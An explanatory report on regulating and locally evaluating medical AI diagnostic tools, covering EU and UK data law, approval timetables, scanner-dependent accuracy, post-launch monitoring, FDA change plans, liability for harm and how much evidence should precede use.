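In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so a maker that received coded X-rays but could not link them to patients might have fallen outside the GDPR more easily.

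The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition but would allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. Negotiations on a final text can start only when Parliament has agreed its own position.

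The Council's text would also let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" to use personal data for AI. The campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and argues that the promised safeguards add nothing to existing law. Its criticism applies less to public hospitals, which cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks. A private maker could gain more from the clause, but it would still need a separate legal ground to use health data, so the new rule on sensitive data may matter more for diagnostic tools.

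### One tool from data request to launch

Suppose a company has built a tool that finds nodules on chest X-rays, and an English hospital agrees to test it. The tool has no UKCA or CE mark. The hospital sponsors the research, takes about 5,000 patients' chest X-rays a month and runs the tool on its own computers. A possible timetable is:

| Month | Step | Must come before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital defines the purpose and signs a processing agreement with the maker | The maker's access to any personal data |
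| 2–3 | The hospital completes an impact assessment, and the HRA approves the research | The test on stored films |
| 4–5 | **Test on stored films.** Radiology staff remove identifiers from 13,900 patients' films, and researchers run the tool | |
| 6–8 | An ethics committee approves the silent trial; researchers obtain section 251 support; the hospital updates its impact assessment and patient notices | The silent trial |
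| 9–18 | **Silent trial.** The tool reads three months of new films, and researchers follow the patients for six more months and analyse the results | |
| 19–21 | An ethics committee approves the live trial; the maker notifies the MHRA at least 60 days ahead; the hospital updates its impact assessment again | The live trial |
| 22–33 | **Live trial.** Radiologists see the tool's output for patients who have agreed to take part | |
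| 34–39 | An approved body certifies the tool, and the maker registers it with the MHRA | Sale and ordinary use |
| 40 | The hospital completes an impact assessment for routine care, signs a new agreement with the maker and tells patients about the new use | Launch |
| 41 | **Launch** | |

The test on stored films needs no section 251 support because only radiology staff see identifiable films. The silent trial needs it because researchers outside the care team have to follow named patients without asking for their consent. In the live trial, patients' explicit consent replaces that support. At launch, the purpose changes from research to care, so the hospital needs a different ground for using health data, but it does not normally need an ethics committee's approval.

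If the tool were already certified for this use, the hospital could skip the notice to the MHRA and the wait for certification. It might also treat a local check as service evaluation instead of research, which would avoid the ethics committee but can create more paperwork when many hospitals take part. Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research* that a research sponsor completes one impact assessment for all sites, while in a service evaluation each hospital is a separate controller and needs its own.

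The timetable could easily slip. Gilbert and colleagues report on a workshop about three trials of AI tools across several NHS organisations. Participants said that each hospital used different forms and interpreted the law differently. One participant found it easier to test a drug in humans for the first time than to evaluate an AI product already on the market. The organisers had invited people partly because of such difficulties, so the workshop does not show how common these difficulties are.

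There is a national form for impact assessments, but few hospitals seem to use it. They have a reason to keep their own procedures, because each controller is legally responsible for its own decision. Participants also described hospitals where the safety team waited for an approved impact assessment while the data-protection team waited for the safety review. That delay is easier to avoid, and the hospital in this example could do so by deciding in the first month which team will sign first.

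## What must a hospital check before and after it switches a tool on?

A regulator authorises a tool for an intended use, not for a particular hospital, so the hospital must check whether the tool works with its own scanners, patients and staff. It must keep checking after launch, because any of these can change.

### Why an authorised tool can fail at a new site

Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease ran into problems in Thailand that had little to do with how well it recognised the disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The software rejected unclear photographs because a blur can hide damage. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according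 to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

Under the study's original rule, every patient with a rejected image had to see an eye specialist. At a clinic that screens 1,000 people, rejecting the images of a fifth of them would lead to 200 referrals that were not based on any sign of disease. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed this rule during the study. Eye specialists then reviewed the rejected images and the patients' records first, which spared some people a journey and a day off work.

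A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found the software about as good as retina specialists. Of its positive results, 79.2% were correct, compared with 75.6% of the specialists'. A test on clear stored photographs would therefore have measured the software's accuracy fairly but missed the problem in the clinics.

Sometimes the equipment does affect accuracy. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a CE-marked cancer detector on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The software gives each mammogram a score, and the researchers compared a single threshold of 23 with a separate threshold for each make of machine:

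| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, single threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Women flagged, single threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Women flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |

Separate thresholds helped, but the software still missed 8 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machines. An executive at the software's maker told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the missed cancers.

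Thirty-five cancers is a small number, so the 95% interval for the 65.7% is wide, from 48% to 81%. The study simulated software that recalls women by itself, whereas the maker intends a radiologist to read each image with it. That makes the missed cancers less alarming. But the median score for cancers that screening had found was 75 on the Siemens machines and 28 on the Philips ones, so a radiologist used to the Siemens scores might be wrongly reassured by a 28.

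It is not unusual for a tool to perform worse in ordinary use. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a pooled analysis of software that detects bleeding in the brain, found that the sensitivity of commercial tools was about 8 percentage points lower in real-world use than in controlled studies.

### Countries that rely on foreign clearance

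Many poorer countries have too few specialists to assess every device, so their regulators rely partly or wholly on an American clearance or a CE mark. WHO encourages regulators to use each other's work, provided each remains responsible for its own decisions. Relying on another regulator makes sense for checks that do not depend on the country, such as whether the maker tests its software properly, but less sense for accuracy, which depends on the patients.

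Among people without nodules, an AI nodule reader might correctly leave unflagged 90% of those with unscarred lungs but only 60% of those with lung scars from old tuberculosis. If 2% of the nodule-free people in the original study had such scars, the tool's overall specificity would be 89.4%. In a district where 25% have them, it would be 82.5%, and false alarms would rise from about 11 to 18 per 100 people without nodules. The foreign regulator would not have been wrong, because it assessed the tool for different patients.

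Local testing is possible in countries with limited resources. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial in Brazil, describes how researchers ran several chest X-ray models on 1,092 stored films before the trial. The models caught every pneumothorax but only 55% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The tuberculosis model had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 71%.

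Two chest radiologists read 586 of those films. A district hospital that wants the software because it has no radiologist cannot do the same, but a health ministry or teaching hospital could test each tool once on the country's common scanners and share the results. WHO set a precedent in 2021 when it recommended X-ray software for tuberculosis screening and also issued a toolkit for choosing the threshold from local data.

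### A local check, step by step

Suppose an English hospital that X-rays the chests of 5,000 patients a month wants to buy a certified AI tool that checks for lung nodules. The hospital first compares the maker's intended use with its own plans. If the maker intends the tool to assist a radiologist, but the hospital wants to use it to decide which X-rays no radiologist will read, the certificate does not cover the plan. It may also not cover X-rays of children or those taken with a portable machine.

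The hospital then runs the exact version it would buy on consecutive local films and compares the output with a reference standard. It should also count the films the tool cannot process. Blum and colleagues had to exclude 4,256 mammograms because one site's machine was incompatible with the software for most of the study period, and a hospital would want to discover such an incompatibility before signing a contract. *ESR Essentials*, advice from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, also recommends asking local clinicians how common the disease is, since the tool's predictive values depend on it.

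The hospital next checks the tool's results for each scanner, age group, sex and ethnic group. If the tool performs badly for one group, the hospital can choose not to use it on those patients or arrange an extra human reading for them. The hospital also chooses the threshold for flagging a patient, and the best threshold on paper may flag more people than the hospital can follow up. If the tool flags 540 patients a month and radiologists send a quarter of them for a CT scan, the hospital needs 135 scanner appointments a month.

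A few radiologists then use the tool under supervision for several weeks. This workflow trial should show whether results arrive in time, who receives urgent flags at night and how often radiologists disagree with the software. A similar trial in one Thai clinic would probably have exposed the lighting problem within days.

A hospital must put someone in charge of the tool's risks. In England, a safety standard called DCB0160 requires health organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician who oversees a written record of hazards and how the hospital controls them. The officer also needs the authority to have the tool switched off, because the post is of little use without it.

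A hospital can switch the tool off safely only if it has an exit plan. Under the plan, named people read the films instead, the previous version stays available, and the hospital can leave the contract if the tool performs badly. The hospital needs some of these readers even while the tool is on. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, point out that a service using AI as its second reader still needs a person for the cases that the software cannot process.

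### What fifty ill patients can and cannot show

If 1% of the hospital's patients have nodules, a month of films will include about 50 of them. Suppose the tool flags 45, a sensitivity of 90%. For a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ patients, a common formula for the 95% confidence interval, which works better in small samples than the simplest one, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

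With $\hat{p} = 0.9$ and $n = 50$, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. A sample of this size is enough to reject a tool that misses half the nodules, but not to distinguish a very good tool from a mediocre one.

A decline in sensitivity is even harder to detect. If the true sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, comparing 50 ill patients from one month with 50 from another would detect the fall less than a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 196 ill patients before the change and 196 after, or four months of films for each period. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, each period must include about 680 ill patients, which takes more than a year.

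Hospitals can get a precise estimate faster by pooling their results. If ten hospitals each have 50 ill patients and the tool flags 450 of the 500, the confidence interval narrows to between 87% and 92%. But the total can hide a failure at one hospital. It would also be 450 if the tool flagged 46 of 50 at nine hospitals and only 36 of 50 at the tenth.

The pooled results therefore need to be broken down by scanner and software version as well as by hospital. In the Swiss study, the single threshold gave a sensitivity of 83.8% overall but only 65.7% on one make of machine. Grouping by manufacturer alone may not be enough, because *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that image-processing settings and versions varied across 498 British systems.

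### Watching for decline

After launch, the hospital soon learns which flagged patients had nodules, because they have further tests. It may not learn about the nodules the tool missed for months or years. Checking the unflagged films by hand is slow. If the tool misses 5 nodules among the 4,460 patients it leaves unflagged each month, a radiologist would have to reread about 900 films for each one found. Linking the results to later scans and cancer registries takes less work, but the hospital has to wait for those records.

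Many hospitals will therefore watch the alert rate, the share of patients whom the tool flags. Kelly and colleagues did this when they ran Google's mammogram reader silently at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. They had set the thresholds using images about eight years older. After two weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

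The software still ranked the images well, with an AUC of 0.98, so the researchers raised the threshold. Its recall rates at the two services fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The researchers had wanted it to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader, and only one service met that target.

A hospital that monitors only alert rates can detect a large increase in false alarms but could overlook an increase in missed disease, which is more dangerous. The hospital with the nodule reader gets 540 alerts a month, of which 45 are true and 495 are false. If specificity drops from 90% to 87%, the total rises to nearly 690, well outside the ordinary monthly variation of about 43 either way. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, the total falls by 5, which is too small a change to notice.

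In a British study, *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that a software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the recall rate of a commercial AI cancer detector, which would then have recalled 47.7% of women. Resetting the detector's threshold brought this down to 13.0%. With a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, the detector would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found.

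The AI had not changed, so its maker might have had no reason to warn anybody. Hospitals should therefore retest the tool after a new scanner, a scanner upgrade or a new imaging protocol. Changes in patients matter too, although a higher alert rate may then be correct. For example, a tool that detects pneumonia should flag more people during an outbreak.

The hospital should decide in advance what would make it pause the tool, because staff may already depend on the tool by the time something goes wrong. For the nodule reader, it could investigate if monthly alerts fall outside the range of 497 to 583, and pause the tool at once if alerts double or a review finds that it missed several obvious nodules. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends finding the exact cause of a problem before changing the model, then repeating every pre-launch test.

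### When the software itself changes

Makers also update the AI. In the United States, a maker normally has to submit a new application to the FDA to make a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan is an exception. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains.

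The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts. It lists the specific changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The device must stay within its intended use. A plan for the nodule reader might work like this:

| Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|
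| Retrain on films from two named scanner models; sensitivity and specificity stay above the plan's limits on new test films | The maker may release the update |
| The same retraining, but specificity falls below the limit | The maker may not release it under the plan |
| Extend the tool from adults to children | Outside the plan; needs a new application |
| Add a diagnosis of tuberculosis | Outside the plan; needs a new application |

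Such plans let the maker fix a weakness like the one on the Philips machines without waiting for another review. But the maker tests the update on its own films, and an update that improves average performance can still make the tool worse at one hospital. A purchase contract should require notice of each update and give the hospital time to retest before installing it.

The EU's AI Act also lets makers have some future changes assessed in advance, and the UK's National Commission wants the MHRA to create a similar mechanism, according to HTN.

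### Do hospitals do this?

In the United States, most hospitals report some local testing. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of hospitals that use predictive models with their health record systems:

| Check in 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | "Don't know" |
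|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their tools. Only 51% of hospitals answered the survey, and it did not measure the quality of their tests, so a check on 50 ill patients would count as much as one on 500. The figures also cover some models that predict missed appointments or help with billing.

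The "don't know" answers are worrying because they usually come from the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, is named after this kind of problem. In the survey, 74% of hospitals made more than one person or group accountable for evaluation. This can provide a second check, but each may also assume that another has done the work.

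According to the University of Minnesota, an earlier study of the 2023 survey found that 61% of hospitals tested for accuracy and 44% for bias. Chang and colleagues give similar shares for hospitals that tested all or most of their models that year. Local testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Patients at poorer hospitals may therefore be the most exposed to tools that nobody has tested locally.

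HTN reports that the UK's National Commission wants to give hospitals more help through an "AI readiness toolbox" tailored to particular products. Hospitals would contribute their own methods of controlling risk and could consult those of others. Contracts would state which risks the maker controls and which the hospital controls, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden after launch. The Commission also wants more regular reports on how tools perform.

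*Shaping Safer AI Adoption*, from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, describes an early project to help hospitals adopt AI tools safely, commissioned by NHS England and the Health Foundation. The project distinguishes being ready to decide whether to adopt a tool from being ready to use it safely. Its checklist covers the possible harms of a single tool, the controls a hospital already has in place and the gaps.

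A small hospital may not have the 196 ill patients needed to detect a decline in sensitivity, even if it follows a checklist that includes this check. The toolbox would be much more useful if hospitals had to share test results in a common format, as well as advice.

### Who answers for harm?

If a tool contributes to a missed cancer in England, the patient is far more likely to bring a claim against the NHS hospital than against the developer, according to NHS Resolution's *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*. NHS Resolution pays such claims through its schemes, which cover care that involves AI.

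English courts have not yet settled how negligence law applies to these tools. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) summarises a legal statement that offers non-binding guidance. According to that guidance, courts are likely to keep the existing test, which is whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted as the clinician did and whether that view is logically defensible. A radiologist who accepts the nodule reader's output without properly looking at the film could fail that test, and a radiologist who refuses without good reason to use a tool that works could one day fail it too.

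The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence. It also has a duty of care that it cannot pass on, so blaming a defective tool is unlikely to protect it. If the hospital installed the nodule reader on scanners that nobody had tested it with, or failed to train the staff, the patient would have a strong case.

The law protects patients least when everyone at the hospital acted reasonably but the software was wrong. There may then be no negligence, which leaves the patient to pursue the maker. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a patient does not have to prove negligence, only that a defective product caused the harm. But standalone software may not count as a product. A patient might therefore have a claim under the Act if the algorithm was built into a scanner, but not if the same algorithm was installed separately.

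The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the definition. The EU has already changed its own through a new directive that treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. In the United States, patients can sue under state law, but the Supreme Court has shielded devices with premarket approval from many of these claims. Most AI tools have 510(k) clearance instead, which largely does not give them that protection.

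The Medical Protection Society fears that clinicians will become a "liability sink", held responsible for software errors. It defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in the outcome. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that the Society welcomed the National Commission's recognition of this risk but regretted that the Commission made no specific recommendation on product liability. The criticism seems fair, because contracts can divide the cost between a hospital and a maker but do not give a patient a claim where neither was negligent.

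A hospital that pays compensation can try to recover some of it from the maker. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to require makers to carry enough insurance and to agree in advance how recovery would work. It also recommends recording which version of a tool was in use at any time, how staff monitored it and why a clinician followed or overrode its advice. Without those records, a hospital may not be able to show whether the software, the threshold or the radiologist was at fault.

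## How much evidence should be required before patients are exposed to a tool?

Few people would let makers sell a diagnostic tool without any testing. Most of the dispute is about how much evidence must come before sale and how much can be collected afterward from patients in ordinary care.

### Three positions

Supporters of trials want proof that a tool helps patients before hospitals adopt it widely. *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, an opinion article about the NHS's plan to spend £10 billion on AI over three years, points out that new medicines are already expected to meet this standard. Faulty software can also harm many patients, because it repeats its mistake in every hospital that uses it. The older mammogram software had been on the American market for 17 years when Lehman and colleagues found that it did not help radiologists.

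A trial also gets harder to run after launch, because hospitals come to depend on the tool and its maker has less reason to pay for a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues found evaluations of patient outcomes for only 3 of 1,357 AI devices. Since a trial of every tool is impossible, the case for a trial before launch is strongest for tools that change who gets a diagnosis or treatment.

Others would match the evidence to the risk and gather more of it while the tool is in use. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper treats advice on a poison ivy rash as low risk and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care as high risk. The first might need only a test on past cases and the second a study with real patients. In *Aligning vision and reality*, Das-Gupta and Begley (2026) want a similar tiered system in Britain, along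 with national platforms that test algorithms independently. They would also track clinical outcomes and known types of failure after launch. This approach concentrates effort where mistakes matter most, but it depends on somebody collecting the later evidence and acting on it.

The argument for lighter entry rules starts from the harm that delay causes. A patient whose cancer goes unnoticed because a good tool is still being tested is as badly off as one whose cancer a bad tool misses. Existing care is also flawed. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, a British charity, and sat on the UK's National Commission, calls access to care today "neither perfectly equitable nor perfectly safe" in *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead* (2026), although she wants better testing, not less.

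Innolitics adds that a study done before sale covers only one version of the software and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps makers get their products authorised, so its clients would gain from lighter rules, but its point about versions is sound.

Many patients already use AI without waiting for regulators. In a UK study reported by King's Health Partners (2026), one in seven people had used AI instead of seeing a GP, a quarter of them because NHS waits were too long. Almost no regulated alternatives exist. Innolitics describes a narrow exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. It converses with patients but follows a fixed underlying protocol.

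Of the people in the UK study who had used AI for health advice, 59% said it had been good for their physical health. This is weak evidence of benefit, because they cannot know how they would have fared without it. Bean and colleagues also found that people with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than people without one. The popularity of untested chatbots is a reason to offer patients a better tool soon, but someone still has to show that it is better.

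### When is a test worth the delay?

A simple sum shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a tool will be obsolete in $H$ years and a test would take $t$ of them. The tool helps with probability $p$, in which case it prevents $b$ deaths per thousand patients. Otherwise it causes $h$ deaths per thousand. For every thousand patients a year, the expected number of deaths prevented over the tool's life is

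$$\text{launch now: } H\,[\,pb - (1-p)h\,] \qquad\qquad \text{test first: } (H-t)\,pb$$

because after a test, only a tool that helps goes into use. Testing first is better when

$$t\,p\,b < H\,(1-p)\,h$$

The left side is the benefit that patients lose by waiting, and the right side is the harm they avoid. With $p = 0.7$, $b = 2$, $h = 1$ and $H = 10$, a two-year test is just worth the delay (2.8 against 3), but a three-year test is not (4.2 against 3).

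For a service that sees 100,000 patients a year, the same figures give:

| Choice | Expected net deaths prevented in ten years |
|---|---|
| Launch at once | 1,100 |
| Two-year test, nobody uses the tool meanwhile | 1,120 |
| Three-year test, nobody uses the tool meanwhile | 980 |
| Three-year test, a tenth of patients get the tool meanwhile | 1,013 |
| Three-year test, half of patients get the tool meanwhile | 1,145 |
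| Launch at once, withdraw a harmful tool after three years | 1,310 |

How long a test is worth waiting for depends heavily on $p$. The limit is five years if the tool has an even chance of helping, but just under seven months if the chance is 90%. People who disagree about trials may therefore disagree about how often promising tools turn out to help. The limit also depends on how much harm a bad tool would do. If it caused as many deaths as a good one prevented, the limit at $p = 0.7$ would double to more than four years, which supports asking for more evidence when a mistake could be serious.

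The basic calculation assumes that the test always gives the right answer and that, without a test, nobody notices for ten years that a tool is harmful. It subtracts the delay from the time the tool is in use, which suits software that a newer version will soon replace. It also leaves out the cost of the test and anything researchers learn from it about similar tools.

Using the tool during the test reduces the harm caused by waiting, but only if many patients are included. A randomised trial across the whole service would give the tool to half of all patients, which makes even a three-year test worthwhile. Staged authorisation, which would start with a supervised tenth of patients, prevents much less of that harm. Close supervision makes little difference to this. Even if it prevented every death from a bad tool in that first group, the net number of lives saved would rise only from 1,013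 to 1,022.

Limiting the tool to a small group of patients also makes a trial take longer. If 2% of patients die without the tool, a trial needs about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.8%. The whole service could enrol both groups in about a year and a half. If only a tenth of patients got the tool, the trial would take about four years, even with everyone else as the comparison group.

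Launching at once with good monitoring looks best in the table, but that result depends on someone noticing the harm within three years. Some faults show up quickly. Kelly and colleagues saw within two weeks that Google's mammogram reader was recalling too many women. One extra death per thousand patients is much harder to see. At a hospital with 1,000 such patients a year, deaths would rise from about 20 to 21. Across the whole service they would rise from 2,000 to 2,100, and a bad influenza winter could hide that rise or cause a similar one. If nobody notices, the total falls back to 1,100. Anyone who wants to replace testing with monitoring should therefore have to show, before launch, how large a harm the monitoring would detect and how soon.

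### Would hospitals gather good evidence?

Dixon's account of the NHS gives some reason to doubt local evaluations. She considers formal research in the NHS generally good, if not always quick or cheap, but says local evaluations "can be of very mixed quality". She writes that many are weak and that there are often strong incentives to overclaim the results. She wants the NHS to strengthen and standardise these evaluations.

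The AI in Health and Care Award, a national programme, shows how hard it is to evaluate AI tools well. It distributed more than £100 million between 2020 and 2024 and included independent evaluations of 13 AI technologies in real use. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations* reports that only two of the 13 were planned as randomised trials. The rest compared results before and after the technology was introduced, and some also made comparisons with a similar site that did not use it.

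Some hospitals could not randomise because they had already installed the AI technology, and some projects did not want to delay its introduction. Before-and-after studies also allowed suppliers to update their software during the study. NHS England concludes that these designs suit AI better than randomised trials and recommends them for future programmes.

That advice is practical, but following it makes it much harder to separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed. One of the technologies analysed brain scans of stroke patients, but it came in a platform that also let radiologists view the scans remotely. In a simple before-and-after comparison, any benefit from faster image sharing would have looked like an effect of the AI. The evaluators used interviews and similar methods to separate the two. These methods can explain how staff used the tool, but they cannot measure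 its effect on patients as precisely as a comparison group can.

These evaluations had specialist teams and expert oversight, so they differ from the local studies that Dixon criticises. A hospital working alone will probably find it even harder to arrange a fair comparison. Independent evaluation was also useful, because some of the evaluators' accuracy results differed from those the companies had reported. Much of this supports Dixon's view. However, NHS England reviewed the programme when only four of the 13 projects had interim results, so its review is better evidence about the projects' designs than about their findings.

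NHS England advises allowing at least two years to evaluate a tool across several sites, including several months to record how care worked before the tool was introduced. Hospitals that start planning after launch can no longer collect that baseline properly. A regulator that accepts less evidence before sale should therefore require the plan, the funding and the comparison group to be in place on the first day of use.

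### Can a regulator match evidence to risk?

Evidence requirements can match a tool's risk only if makers and regulators agree on what that risk is. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's two risk scales, one for independence and one for consequences. The Chamber's members include device makers and developers of foundation models, so they have a financial interest in the details. The Chamber objects that the FDA gives no clear criteria for placing a product on either scale, which means makers could describe similar devices differently. This objection seems correct.

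The Chamber also fears that sharp lines between levels of risk would encourage makers to design around the lines instead of reducing risk. For example, if "you should go to hospital" required a trial but "you may wish to consider going to hospital" required only a test on past cases, a maker would have a reason to soften the wording. The danger is real, but the FDA has not drawn such lines. According to Innolitics, it treats the strength of advice as a continuum.

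The Chamber also wants the FDA to count the harm of sending people to hospital unnecessarily as well as the harm of failing to send them. Innolitics reports that the proposed tests would penalise both errors, which largely meets this request.

The Chamber is less convincing when it asks the FDA not to presume that tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals. It is right that a tool collecting information for a later appointment is safer than one telling a patient to change a dose immediately, but patients often cannot check what a tool tells them. In its paper, the FDA says only that tools for patients may rank higher on the scale of consequences, which is consistent with the Chamber's example.

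The Chamber's disagreement with the FDA over testing "competency" is partly about wording. The FDA's ten proposed areas for benchmarks already include specific tasks, such as recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions and calculating doses. Which areas are chosen would depend on the device's intended use and risk. The Chamber also asks for examples of when a silent trial would be enough to support an application. Those examples would help makers more than a change of wording, because makers would know which study to run.

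### What people want

The UK's National Commission ran a call for evidence on the rules from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026. It received 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals. 73% of respondents thought the current rules were insufficient for safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*.

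The MHRA (2026) published the answers by group. On whether the rules hold back innovation or leave too much uncontrolled, the groups differed sharply:

| Group | Too restrictive or somewhat restrictive | Too loose or somewhat loose |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 65% | – |
| Healthcare providers | 48% | 38% |
| Healthcare professionals | 37% | 52% |
| Patients and public | – | 77% |

Yet 57% to 65% of each group, including industry, said the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. A company can hold both views if it finds the paperwork slow and the evidence rules too vague. Respondents were not asked whether by "insufficient" they meant too weak, too unclear or badly suited to AI, so the groups may agree less than they appear to. The industry group also included the bodies that certify devices, whose interests differ from the makers'.

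The respondents volunteered to take part. People with strong opinions or a commercial interest are more likely to answer such a call, so the 73% and 77% figures are not estimates of British public opinion.

The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 people, conducted mostly online between July and October 2025. The sample matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic group. When asked which mattered more, 72% chose having a lot of evidence that AI tools work, and 28% chose having the tools available quickly. Respondents also preferred a human check of the tool's output to getting test results as fast as possible, by 70% to 30%. But they weren't told how long the wait would be or how much safer the tool would become, so the survey doesn't show whether people would accept a delay of two years or five.

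Workshops give people time to consider such details. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, commissioned by the Health Foundation, describes three workshops in March and April 2026 with 78 people from York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. The group broadly reflected the UK population, but it was too small to give reliable percentages.

Participants put accuracy first and valued speed as a secondary benefit that could cut waits once accuracy and human oversight were assured. They wanted stricter rules for diagnosis than for administrative work, continuous monitoring, and a regulator able to step in when problems appear. These preferences are closest to the view that the evidence required should match the risk. Participants also generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician in a real-world setting, given enough time. A maker could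 meet this high standard for the quality of the tool's work without showing that patients live longer or recover better.
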